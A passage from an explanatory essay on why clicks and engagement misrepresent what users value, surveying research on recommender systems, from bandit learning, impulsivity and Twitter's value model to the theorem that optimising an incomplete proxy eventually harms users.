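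The same rule can fail badly when the user is still learning what she likes. Suppose a user knows that cycling videos satisfy her half the time. Pottery videos would satisfy her 80% of the time, but she has never seen one. She tries one, gets a dull one, and from then on asks for whichever kind has the better average so far, which is cycling. The recommender counts one request for pottery and a growing number for cycling, infers that she prefers cycling, and plays nothing else. She never finds out that she was unlucky, and each later video is 30 percentage points less likely to satisfy her than a pottery video would have been. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a machine that copies her most frequent choice can lock each other into a bad option in this way.

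A recommender that allows for her learning can get her out of it by playing each kind of video occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping. Her average for pottery then approaches 80%, she starts asking for it, and pottery eventually becomes her most frequent request. Chan and colleagues show that this works for anyone who most often asks for the option with the best average so far. The method is slow, however, because the new requests have to outnumber the old ones.

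A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. A user who follows a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift asks for the same thing again if the last item satisfied her and otherwise switches to something else at random. On her own, she abandons even her favourite kind of video after every disappointment, so her regret grows in proportion to time. But each request reveals whether she liked the last item, so a machine given her strategy can reconstruct every reward without observing it directly. It can then run the best available bandit algorithm, and the pair does as well as an ideal learner with direct access to the rewards.

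In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, a person who played win-stay, lose-shift with a machine's help had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Regret was twice as high when the machine wrongly assumed that the person already knew her tastes. For a learner who mostly picked the arm that had performed best so far, help from a machine with the right model of her added 2.13 to total reward, while help from one that assumed she already knew her tastes subtracted 3.95. Across twelve strategies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when a person's early choices revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

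A machine that accounts for people's learning also needs an accurate model of how they learn. A simulated user that followed win-stay, lose-shift lost 2.21 when the machine modelled it as a much more sophisticated learner. All the users were simulated, and Chan and colleagues list realistic models of human learning as future work.

Some of the same researchers had already tested people in a related game. For *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues recruited 52 people online to play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. In the assisted games, each player named a machine, saw an algorithm's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Playing alone, people had an average regret of 23 and two of the algorithms had 22 and 23. But people paired with the slightly better algorithm had about 6 points less regret than people paired with the other.

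Players switched to the suggested machine only about once in 30 pulls. The suggestions seem to have changed what people tried later. If this also happens in feeds, a recommendation that a user ignores today may still influence her clicks next week, and an observer who treats those clicks as independent evidence of her tastes will partly be measuring the recommender's influence. However, the slot machines had fixed odds and paid out in points, so the experiment shows how people learn about the outside world but doesn't directly show how they discover what they enjoy.

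### Impulse and reflection

Someone can know exactly what she likes and still not act on it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens when she opens the app:

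- v, the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
- W, the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more, which the paper calls the span of the content.
- p, the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this moreishness, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

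A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

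System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows an invented example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Value of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |
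| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of session length would show the same rise for the second and third feeds, from five items to nine, even though the user gains 4 units from one and loses 4 from the other. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until a session is worth nothing to her, and then she quits. An engineer watching the engagement figures would therefore have no warning before the platform lost a heavy user.

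Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that appeals to system 1 may also have value to system 2. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.80, the value of a session climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55. It then falls to zero when p is about 0.90, where engagement is highest. A platform that started with a dull feed could therefore raise engagement for some time and correctly believe that it was helping users.

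Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. The engaging content may be harder to stop consuming, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos on something that one short video could have explained. The second problem can occur even if users have perfect self-control, so removing autoplay wouldn't solve it.

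The number of recommendations on a screen also matters. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10% chance of tempting system 1, the chance that at least one does is 65%. More options help system 2 find something good but give it fewer opportunities to decide. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although they also construct an example where it is lower.

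A platform can look for signs of moreishness without measuring p directly:

- It can ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answers with how much they do spend.
- It can insert a suggested break. People who are still interested will carry on, while people who were only hooked will tend to leave.
- It can count visits as well as session length, because long sessions combined with fewer visits suggest that people have learned to stay away.
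- It can survey people after sessions of different lengths. If p is greater than q, reported value eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if q is greater, it eventually rises.

The model is deliberately simple, assuming that every item comes from the same distribution, that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth, and that they form no habits. It is also entirely theoretical, so it shows how engagement and value could diverge but not how often they do. By treating system 2's preferences as what users really want, Kleinberg and colleagues make the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. A reader who thinks some impulsive pleasures are worth having would count those as part of users' interests too. Even a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness fails in this model, because it measures happiness by the length of their visits.

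### The inversion problem

A later paper, *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023), extends the argument to any algorithm that learns from human behaviour when its designers care about a state of mind. It compares such data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long sound takes to return, and the crew can turn those times into distances because physics explains how sound travels through water. Inferring what users want from clicks also requires a theory, but the need is easier to overlook because a click seems to have an obvious meaning.

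Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what a household eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner, who buys small bags of Doritos to restrain herself, finishes every bag in the house, so the pantry gradually switches to large ones. It predicts what she will eat very accurately, and more data would improve its predictions further without making the pantry any better for her.

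Kleinberg and Mullainathan also report evidence from Facebook, where Agan and colleagues audited two algorithms in 2022: Feed, which ranks posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users and posts by white friends lower for Black users. A second audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

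People You May Know did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that this is because people scroll through posts almost automatically, which lets unintended biases into the data, but think before adding a friend. The two products also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause by itself. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias in people's choices, which strengthens the case for their explanation.

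This suggests that designers should record the conditions under which people choose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a parallel from medicine, where studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. Algorithms that learn from radiologists' diagnoses typically have no data on how long the doctor had been working, so they can't give less weight to diagnoses made when the doctor was tired. A recommender could give less weight to clicks made late at night or while scrolling quickly, although someone would first have to show that those clicks are worse evidence of what people want.

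Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise argue that algorithms which learn from behaviour will misrepresent people's preferences wherever psychological biases affect their decisions. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why large datasets may make this worse. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from one person to the next, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained for accuracy will learn them best. This mechanism is plausible, but Lerman argues for it without measuring how much of the engagement on any platform consists of such reactions.

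### Users who shape their own data

Some people behave differently because they know an algorithm is learning from them. A Spotify listener might enjoy a song but not "like" it, because she doesn't want ten more by the same artist. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she didn't enjoy the song. Someone else might avoid watching YouTube with friends whose tastes would affect her recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, use examples like these to argue that recommenders learn from behavior that is partly meant to influence them.

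Cen and colleagues model recommendation as a turn-based game in which the platform chooses what to recommend, the user chooses how to respond, and each has a separate payoff. They call a response truthful if it is the best one for the user right now, without regard to later recommendations. They say a user trusts a platform if responding truthfully at every step is also her best long-term strategy. For example, she can "like" a song simply because she likes it, without expecting this to make her later recommendations worse.

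One of their examples is a film service whose user is sometimes in the mood for comedies and sometimes for dramas. The service recommends three films at a time and models her as having a single, stable taste. If she always responds according to her mood, the service may average the two and recommend films that are half comedy and half drama, which she never wants. Or its recommendations may drift towards her more common mood. She would then do best to use the service only in that mood, and it would never learn about the other.

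The remedy is a button that lets her state her mood. Suppose both moods are equally likely, and she gains half a point when all three films match her mood and nothing when none do. If the service guesses her mood at random and shows three films to match, she gains a quarter of a point and watches 1.5 films on average. With the button, she gains half a point and watches all three. She now has no reason to mislead the service, which also gets more engagement.

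Another example involves a user who wants to hide a sensitive personal trait. If the service learns from everything she watches, she has to skip any film that would reveal the trait, which also makes its estimates of her other tastes worse. The service can win back her trust by not showing her any films that reveal the trait. It loses some information, but she then behaves honestly about everything else.

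Trust in this sense doesn't make clicks a good measure of user value. A person with a weakness for angry posts may click on them freely on a platform she trusts, and regret it later. Strategic behaviour can reveal more than honest behaviour. Someone who avoids clicking on a tempting post because she doesn't want to see more like it is acting on her considered preferences, as type-1 users did in the essay example when they stopped clicking on quarrels. That restraint helped them only when the system accounted for it. A platform that treats every missing click as a lack of interest will misread the Spotify listener, and will be right about the person avoiding tempting posts only by accident.

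How much strategic behaviour matters depends on how many users engage in it. Cen and colleagues cite earlier research in which users adapted their behaviour even when they loved their recommendations, but their own work is theoretical and does not estimate how common this is. A few strategic users would hardly affect a model trained on millions of people, though their own recommendations could still be poor.

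### Where behaviour is a good guide

Behaviour is still useful evidence despite these objections. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call revealed preference an "often acceptable approximation", and much of the smart pantry's shopping is fine. A household that keeps finishing its milk, for example, almost certainly wants more. The earlier observation by Stray and colleagues that search engines and online shops have milder problems than endless feeds is consistent with this.

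Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. Suppose a user's best possible feed would produce sessions of five items worth about 2 units each, or about 5 units per session after subtracting the value of her time. If an item's moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05 and the average value of an item never differs from 2 by more than 0.05, ranking by engagement reduces that value by at most about 0.6 units per session. If p can be as high as 0.5, the upper limit on the loss rises to about 2.6 units, more than half the value of the session.

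Deliberate choice also makes behaviour more informative, which may be why People You May Know did better than Feed in the Facebook audit. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that automatic responses can be as good as careful ones, and sometimes better, when the environment is fairly predictable and people have had plenty of practice. A commuter who always taps the same news briefing has had hundreds of chances to find out whether it is worth her time, while a teenager in her first week on a video app is still clicking partly to experiment.

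A choice is easier to interpret when it has few side effects. Buying a bicycle pump mostly shows that the customer wants a pump. Watching a video to the end also affects what the platform recommends next, so a user who knows this has a reason to stop early even if she is enjoying the video.

These features can vary within a single platform, and even for the same person at different times of day. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how autoplay affects the viewing of different kinds of content. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish, and the platform should be more cautious about treating time spent watching it as a sign that users value it.

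## Estimating value as a hidden variable

A click is weak evidence that a user valued a post. A repost may be stronger evidence, but the designer still has to decide how much stronger. Designers can set the weights by hand or tune them to raise retention, but neither method estimates the probability that a user valued a post she reposted.

Social scientists have long faced this kind of problem because they study things nobody can observe, such as intelligence and socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' methods to computer science. The unobservable thing is called a construct, and a measurement model links it to data by treating it as a latent variable, which researchers estimate from quantities they can observe. The simplest measurement model for socioeconomic status uses income in its place. That assumes that status is the same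 thing as income and that income was recorded correctly. The second assumption can fail, as it did in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system. The system counted earnings over a rolling month, so it could treat a claimant as earning £2,000 a month when two monthly salaries of £1,000 fell within one such period.

Ranking a feed by clicks also relies on a measurement model, which equates value with clicking. Designers who reject that model need a better one.

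### An anchor for the other behaviours

Milli, Belli and Hardt built such a model for Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). They give each recommendation a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values it and 0 if she doesn't. Each possible action, such as clicking or replying, is another yes-or-no variable, and B is the full pattern of actions. They estimate P(V = 1 | B), the probability that she values the item given everything she did, to rank items by that instead of a weighted sum. This probability can depend on the combination of actions, whereas a weighted sum gives a reply the same number of points whatever else the user did.

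The obstacle is that a platform's logs record B but never V. Milli and colleagues get round it with an anchor, A, which is one behaviour whose relation to value the designer is prepared to assume. Favouriting a tweet looks like a candidate, but people also do that to bookmark something or to end a conversation. They chose "See less often", a button on Twitter's notifications, and assumed that nobody presses it on something she values. The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

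- It responds to value. Whatever else a user has done, her chance of pressing the button differs between items she values and items she doesn't.
- It comes last. Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other behaviours.
- A press means the same thing whatever led up to it. Once she has pressed, knowing whether she first opened the item doesn't change the probability that she values it.

Now take all the items that drew one particular pattern of behaviour, b. The platform can count how many of them drew a press and how many didn't. It wants to know how many of them users valued and how many they didn't. Two equations connect the counts to the unknowns:

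P(A=0, b) = P(A=0 | b, V=0) · P(V=0, b) + P(A=0 | b, V=1) · P(V=1, b)

P(A=1, b) = P(A=1 | b, V=0) · P(V=0, b) + P(A=1 | b, V=1) · P(V=1, b)

The four conditional probabilities on the right form a two-by-two matrix. If the designer knows them, inverting the matrix gives P(V=0, b) and P(V=1, b), and dividing the second by P(b) gives the probability of value given b. The assumption that the button responds to value guarantees that the inverse exists. If users pressed equally often whether V was 0 or 1, presses would carry no information about V.

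In an invented case, users press "See less often" on 4% of posts they don't value and never on posts they do. The second equation then has only one term on the right, and the answer simplifies to

P(V=1 | b) = 1 − (press rate after b) / 0.04

| What the user did | Share followed by a press | Probability of value if the rate is 4% | Probability of value if the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposted | 1% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
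| Replied | 1.5% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Clicked | 2% | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens if users actually press the button on only 2% of the posts they don't value. The order stays the same, but the levels change. The logs cannot show which column is right, because any rate from 2% upwards fits the same press counts.

Choosing the rate amounts to assuming how much of the feed people value. Since nobody presses the button on a valued post, the press rate on unvalued posts equals the overall press rate divided by the share of posts that users don't value. If the three groups in the table are equally large, the overall press rate is 1.5%. A rate of 4% then implies that users value 62.5% of these posts, and a rate of 2% implies 25%. Milli and colleagues set the share at one half, and argue that this choice matters little because it only rescales the result.

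That seems fair for ranking posts, but it is less reassuring when the platform has to decide whether to show something at all. Notifications interrupt people, so Twitter might reasonably send only those that users probably value. A notification that draws a reply would pass this test at 4% and fail it at 2%.

The estimates can even rank clicked and unclicked posts in the wrong order if the press rate depends on what the user did beforehand. Suppose users press the button on 4% of the unvalued posts they clicked but only 1% of the unvalued posts they didn't click, perhaps because people look at something before complaining about it. Suppose also that they value half the posts they click and a fifth of the rest. They will then press the button on 2% of clicked posts and 0.8% of unclicked ones. An analyst who applies the 4% rate to everything will conclude that users value 50% of the posts they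 clicked and 80% of the posts they didn't, and that a click is therefore a bad sign.

### Three days of Twitter notifications

Milli and colleagues encountered this problem when they fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users. The data covered push notifications chosen by machine learning, such as a message that several people had liked someone's tweet. Users could open a notification from their phone's home screen or click on it in a tab inside the app, but the "See less often" button appeared only in the tab.

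They compared three versions of the network. The simplest treats all behaviours as independent of one another once value is known. The next adds the steps the app enforces, such as having to open a tweet before retweeting it. The full model also lets opening or clicking affect the chance of pressing the button. These are some of the probabilities of value they obtained, starting from 0.5:

| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | Enforced steps only | Full model |
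|---|---|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the phone | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favouriting | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

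The inversion produces an impossible negative probability when presses follow a behaviour more often than the assumptions allow. In the invented case, a behaviour followed by a press 3% of the time would get a probability of −0.5 at the 2% rate. Milli and colleagues reset such values to zero in their main results and printed the originals in an appendix. The originals are useful because they reveal bad assumptions. The simplest model gave negative values for eight of its thirteen behaviours.

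The second model looked more sensible, but eight of the twelve behaviours other than turning notifications off still lowered the probability of value. The researchers found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after opening or clicking, even though the app didn't require them to do either first. Once the researchers added these dependencies to the model, all twelve behaviours raised the probability of value.

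In the full model, the effect of spending a long time in the app depended on how the user had opened the notification, which fixed weights would miss. A long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone gave a probability of 0.906. A long time after a click in the tab gave 0.641, slightly less than the click alone. Someone in the tab was already using the app, so the time she spends in the app afterwards has little to do with the notification.

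Other results are odd. Lingering for more than 20 seconds counts for more than a retweet or a favourite. Every version of the model treats quoting a tweet as certain proof of value, although people also quote tweets to mock them. Replying scores 0.932, even though the paper opens by warning that users may reply because they are angry. This is probably because people who enjoy arguments don't ask to see fewer of them. "Value" in this model means something close to "not the sort of thing the user would ask to see less often", which requires less than being good for the user by her own standards.

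### Random and chosen notifications

To build the full model, the researchers also needed to know how often users click on or open notifications they value, and how often they do so with the rest. They estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had chosen. Write c₁ for the click rate on valued notifications and c₀ for the rate on unvalued ones. If users value a share r of the random notifications and a share s of the chosen ones, then

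click rate on random notifications = r · c₁ + (1 − r) · c₀

click rate on chosen notifications = s · c₁ + (1 − s) · c₀

Milli and colleagues set r at 0 and s at 0.5. Suppose users click on 5% of random notifications and 12% of chosen ones (both figures are invented). Then c₀ is 5% and c₁ is 2 × 12% − 5% = 19%.

The calculation attributes the whole difference between the two groups to value. But Twitter may have trained its algorithm to get clicks, in which case it would also favour notifications that tempt people without pleasing them. If temptation accounted for 4 of the 7 extra percentage points, c₁ would be 11%. The result also depends on the assumption that users value no random notifications. If they value a fifth of them, c₀ falls to 0.3% and c₁ rises to about 24%, which makes a click almost conclusive evidence that the user values the notification.

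Milli and colleagues acknowledge the temptation problem and call the method a heuristic that gives only a rough estimate. This is the weakest part of the work, because the method is supposed to replace engagement as the target but assumes that an algorithm which may have been trained on engagement delivers more value than chance. A platform could do better by asking a sample of users which notifications they valued and using their answers in place of 0 and 0.5.

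### Judging a measure of value

Milli and colleagues deliberately reported no engagement metrics. If value and engagement differ, a change in engagement can't show whether a measure of value is right. They turned instead to validity, the term psychologists and educational researchers use for how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, a 2025 paper on using language models as judges, summarises Jacobs and Wallach's definitions of the several forms of validity.

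To have content validity, a measure must capture every relevant aspect of the construct. No formula could do this on a platform that records only clicks, so Milli and colleagues argue that platforms should give users richer ways to respond. It also helps to define the construct explicitly. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) borrows a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, who separate a broad background concept from the precise definition that a researcher sets out to measure. In the Twitter study, the anchor and the network supply the precise definition. If the cyclist regrets her two o'clock clips the next morning but never presses a button, that definition does not include her regret.

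A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. The obvious test is whether users say in surveys that they value the items with high scores. Milli and colleagues recommend this test but didn't run it. (Milli later surveyed Twitter users with other co-authors, but to audit the main feed.)

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. If Twitter ranked by estimated value and more users complained or left, its designers would have reason to revise the estimate. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) adds that using a measure changes how people understand the construct. A team that spends years raising a number labelled "value" may start to think of value as whatever the number tracks.

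The Twitter study does offer evidence about internal structure, meaning whether the estimates relate to one another as theory predicts. For example, retweets should count for more than clicks, and they do. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the researchers revised the network when its results looked wrong and then judged the revised version by the same expectations. They did have independent evidence for the links they added, since users pressed the button more often after looking.

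### Several signals on YouTube Shorts

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the closest recent successor. It also treats behaviour as a noisy measurement of hidden value, but it uses no single anchor and doesn't assign a probability to value. It studies YouTube Shorts, where users swipe through a stream of short videos. Twenty seconds of watching means something different for a twenty-second video than for a three-minute one.

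Their model predicts each reaction, such as a like or a completed view, in two parts. A baseline sees only the video's length, the context of the session and how readily this user reacts in general. A separate part sees everything the system knows and explains what the baseline can't. If the prediction is a probability, the two parts add up on a log-odds scale:

log-odds of reaction k = baselineₖ + advantageₖ

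During training, errors in the combined prediction adjust only the advantage, and the baseline learns separately. This discourages the advantage from relearning the effect of video length. In the trained model, predicted watch time rises with video length, as it should, while the score used for ranking stays roughly flat.

The advantage depends on three hidden quantities: how much the user consumes, how actively she responds, and how favourable her response is. A purely statistical model could reverse or mix these quantities without predicting any worse. Chang and colleagues prevent this by specifying in advance which quantities can explain which reactions. Watching can inform only the estimate of consumption, while satisfaction surveys and negative feedback determine which end of the third scale is favourable. Across three models trained from scratch, videos that users liked and videos that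 drew explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on that scale. The ranking score omits how actively the user responds because this does not show whether her response is favourable.

This model predicted likes better than YouTube's existing model (0.319 against 0.252, where 1 is perfect) and completed views slightly worse (0.672 against 0.690). In a 14-day A/B test, it raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. This is much better evidence of practical benefit than the Twitter study had. But Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube calculates enjoyment, so outsiders can't judge how close it comes to user value. They also state that their hidden value describes a user's reaction to one video, not long-term value. Watching for longer than expected still raises a video's score, so a clip that is merely hard to stop watching would presumably benefit.

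### Whether people come back

All these methods use data on what people do with an item. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulse and reflection suggests using visits instead, because the reflective part of the user decides whether to visit. But in that model, the user can only visit or quit. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) replaces this choice with a rate of visiting that rises and falls with the user's experience.

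They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁ · exp(−β₁d) + α₂β₂ · exp(−β₂d) ]

The sum runs over her past sessions, and d is the time since each one. The constant μ covers visits that no earlier session prompted. α₁ is the number of extra visits that a session prompts through impulse, and α₂ is the number it prompts through the value she got from it. Both depend on how well the session's content matches two hidden lists of numbers, one describing what tempts her and the other what she values. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

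Take β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values they use in their simulations, and measure time in days. Two invented sessions each prompt half an extra visit in total:

| Session | α₁ | α₂ | Extra visits in the first six hours | Extra visits after the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tempting | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Mostly valuable | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A platform that only counted return visits would rate the sessions equally. It could distinguish them by the timing of those visits, because the valuable session keeps bringing the user back after the first day.

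Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, visit times and session contents determine all the hidden quantities. The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds and the sessions to be varied enough to reveal all her tastes. It also requires that what she sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. A recommender that updates itself after every visit would break that last condition.

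The tests use only simulated data. The estimates improved with more data and were best when impulse faded much faster than value. When both faded at the same speed, the estimates of what tempted the user and what she valued were badly wrong. Ranking by the recovered values gave the simulated user the highest possible utility. Ranking by temptation and value combined, which stood in for engagement, did well when the two agreed, but gave her almost half the highest possible utility when they conflicted even slightly. Because the same model generated and analysed the data, these results show that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes, but don't show that they do.

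The method also needs a lot of data. The test of fading speeds used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike.

The main objection is that habit also brings people back. The theorem separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but it is an assumption that the slow one reflects value. If a tempting feed gradually trains the cyclist to open the app whenever she is bored, its effect on her visits will last, and the method will count it as something she values. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. They cite evidence that satisfaction and retention are correlated, and expect the method to be a better guide than engagement for users on the whole. That is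 plausible, but a correlation across users may not hold for the heavy users people worry about most.

Companies have meanwhile adopted simpler versions that do not try to separate impulse from value. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that optimising for revisits improved long-term retention in an online experiment with 24 million users. The commercial motive it gives is that sustained engagement usually brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. A platform would therefore want to raise retention whether or not doing so helped users.

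*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's search for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use. The researchers studied people who had used the site on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two. Clicking and light browsing across many topics seemed to predict this increase, but once the researchers allowed for how many images each person had seen, both were linked to a lower chance of it. Saving images and following trails of related ones still predicted the increase. Return visits can therefore help a platform discard some shallow measures of engagement.

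Wang and colleagues also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions. The median gap was 2.2 hours when they divided sessions at five minutes and 2.7 hours when they divided them at twenty. They treat this as a step from deeper activity to retention, while noting that the data are observational. But a quick return may not mean that the session was valuable. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, tempting sessions bring people back soonest, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a long session may be one that the user failed to end. A/B tests at Pinterest showed that ranking with the new signals raised retention, but they did not show whether people were glad to have come back.

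Return visits can also understate value. A cyclist who finds a good guide and fixes her brakes has one less reason to open the app again.

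## Why maximising an incomplete measure can harm users

Clicks, presses of "See less often" and return visits all leave out part of what users value. A measure that rises and falls with user value in the platform's data may stop doing so when the platform optimises for it, because those data come from feeds the platform has already tried and optimisation leads to feeds unlike them.

### Relevance and calm

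Suppose a user wants two things from a feed, relevance (r) and calm (k), and the feed's value to her is r + k. The posts closest to her interests are often the most heated, so the platform can't maximise both. In this invented example, the two are limited by r² + k² ≤ 100. The platform measures only relevance. It starts from a chronological feed and raises relevance as far as it can, giving up no more calm than it has to.

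| Relevance | Calm | Value to the user | Calm lost per extra unit of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 9.17 | 13.17 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 8 | 14.00 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6 | 14.00 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 9.80 | 2 | 11.80 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 | no limit |

At first, each extra unit of relevance reduces calm by a fifth of a unit. Further optimisation starts to hurt the user when relevance reaches 7.07, where each extra unit reduces calm by a full unit. At 9.80 she is only as well off as she was at the start, and at 10 she is worse off than with the unoptimised feed. An analyst who had seen only the first three rows of the table would see relevance and value always rise together, with no sign of the turning point.

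### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for any number of attributes. In its model, a principal cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A shared constraint limits which combinations of attribute levels are possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and maximises it.

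If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could raise the proxy further by reducing that attribute a little more. The user can still end up better off. If calm couldn't fall below 4, the feed in the example would end with a relevance of 9.17 and a value of 13.17, which is a higher value than at the start. The user ends up worse off only if calm can fall below 2.

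The main theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. An attribute the proxy omits must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

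Compactness tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is. It fails if relevance (r) and calm (k) always trade one for one. If a feed's value were r + k, with a limit of r + k ≤ 10, a feed that began at the limit would still be worth 10 as relevance replaced calm, so maximising relevance would never hurt the user.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the recommender optimises a proxy containing any two of these, total utility eventually falls below its starting level. Revenue counts towards utility because the principal is the platform's designer. The theorem therefore covers a company that adopts a poor proxy in good faith and defeats its own aims by optimising it. It doesn't require a conflict between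 company and user. The theorem also doesn't establish when utility starts to fall, so more optimisation could still help in a real feed.

### Stopping early and changing the target

The simplest remedy is to stop at 7.07, but that requires knowing where the peak is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two others.

The machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain, provided the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. In the example, the chronological feed already uses the whole budget, so holding calm at 9.80 would rule out any improvement. But a feed that started with a relevance of 2 and a calm of 6 could raise relevance to 8, increasing its value from 8 to 14. This approach requires the machine to hold constant attributes that its designers may not have listed or be able to measure.

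The designer could instead review the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility from devoting a little more of the shared budget to it. At each review, the designer builds the proxy from the most sensitive attributes. In the example, she would target relevance until it reaches 7.07, where the two sensitivities are equal, and then switch the machine off.

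Correcting the target at reviews works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, for instance by sacrificing calm without gaining relevance. If it might, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Reviews also have to be frequent. If relevance rises by 3 units between reviews, it goes from 2 to 5 to 8 and passes the point where the user's total benefit is highest. If the designer then made calm the target, calm would rise to 9 and relevance would drop to 4.36, leaving the user with a total of 13.36, less than before the correction.

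Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each review the designer targets the most and least sensitive attributes while the machine holds the others constant. On the four-attribute platform this could mean targeting community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call extremely hard to measure. The designer also has to know how much users would gain from a small increase in each attribute, such as calm, and a platform that knew this would already have solved much of the problem.

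### Clicks don't show how much users care

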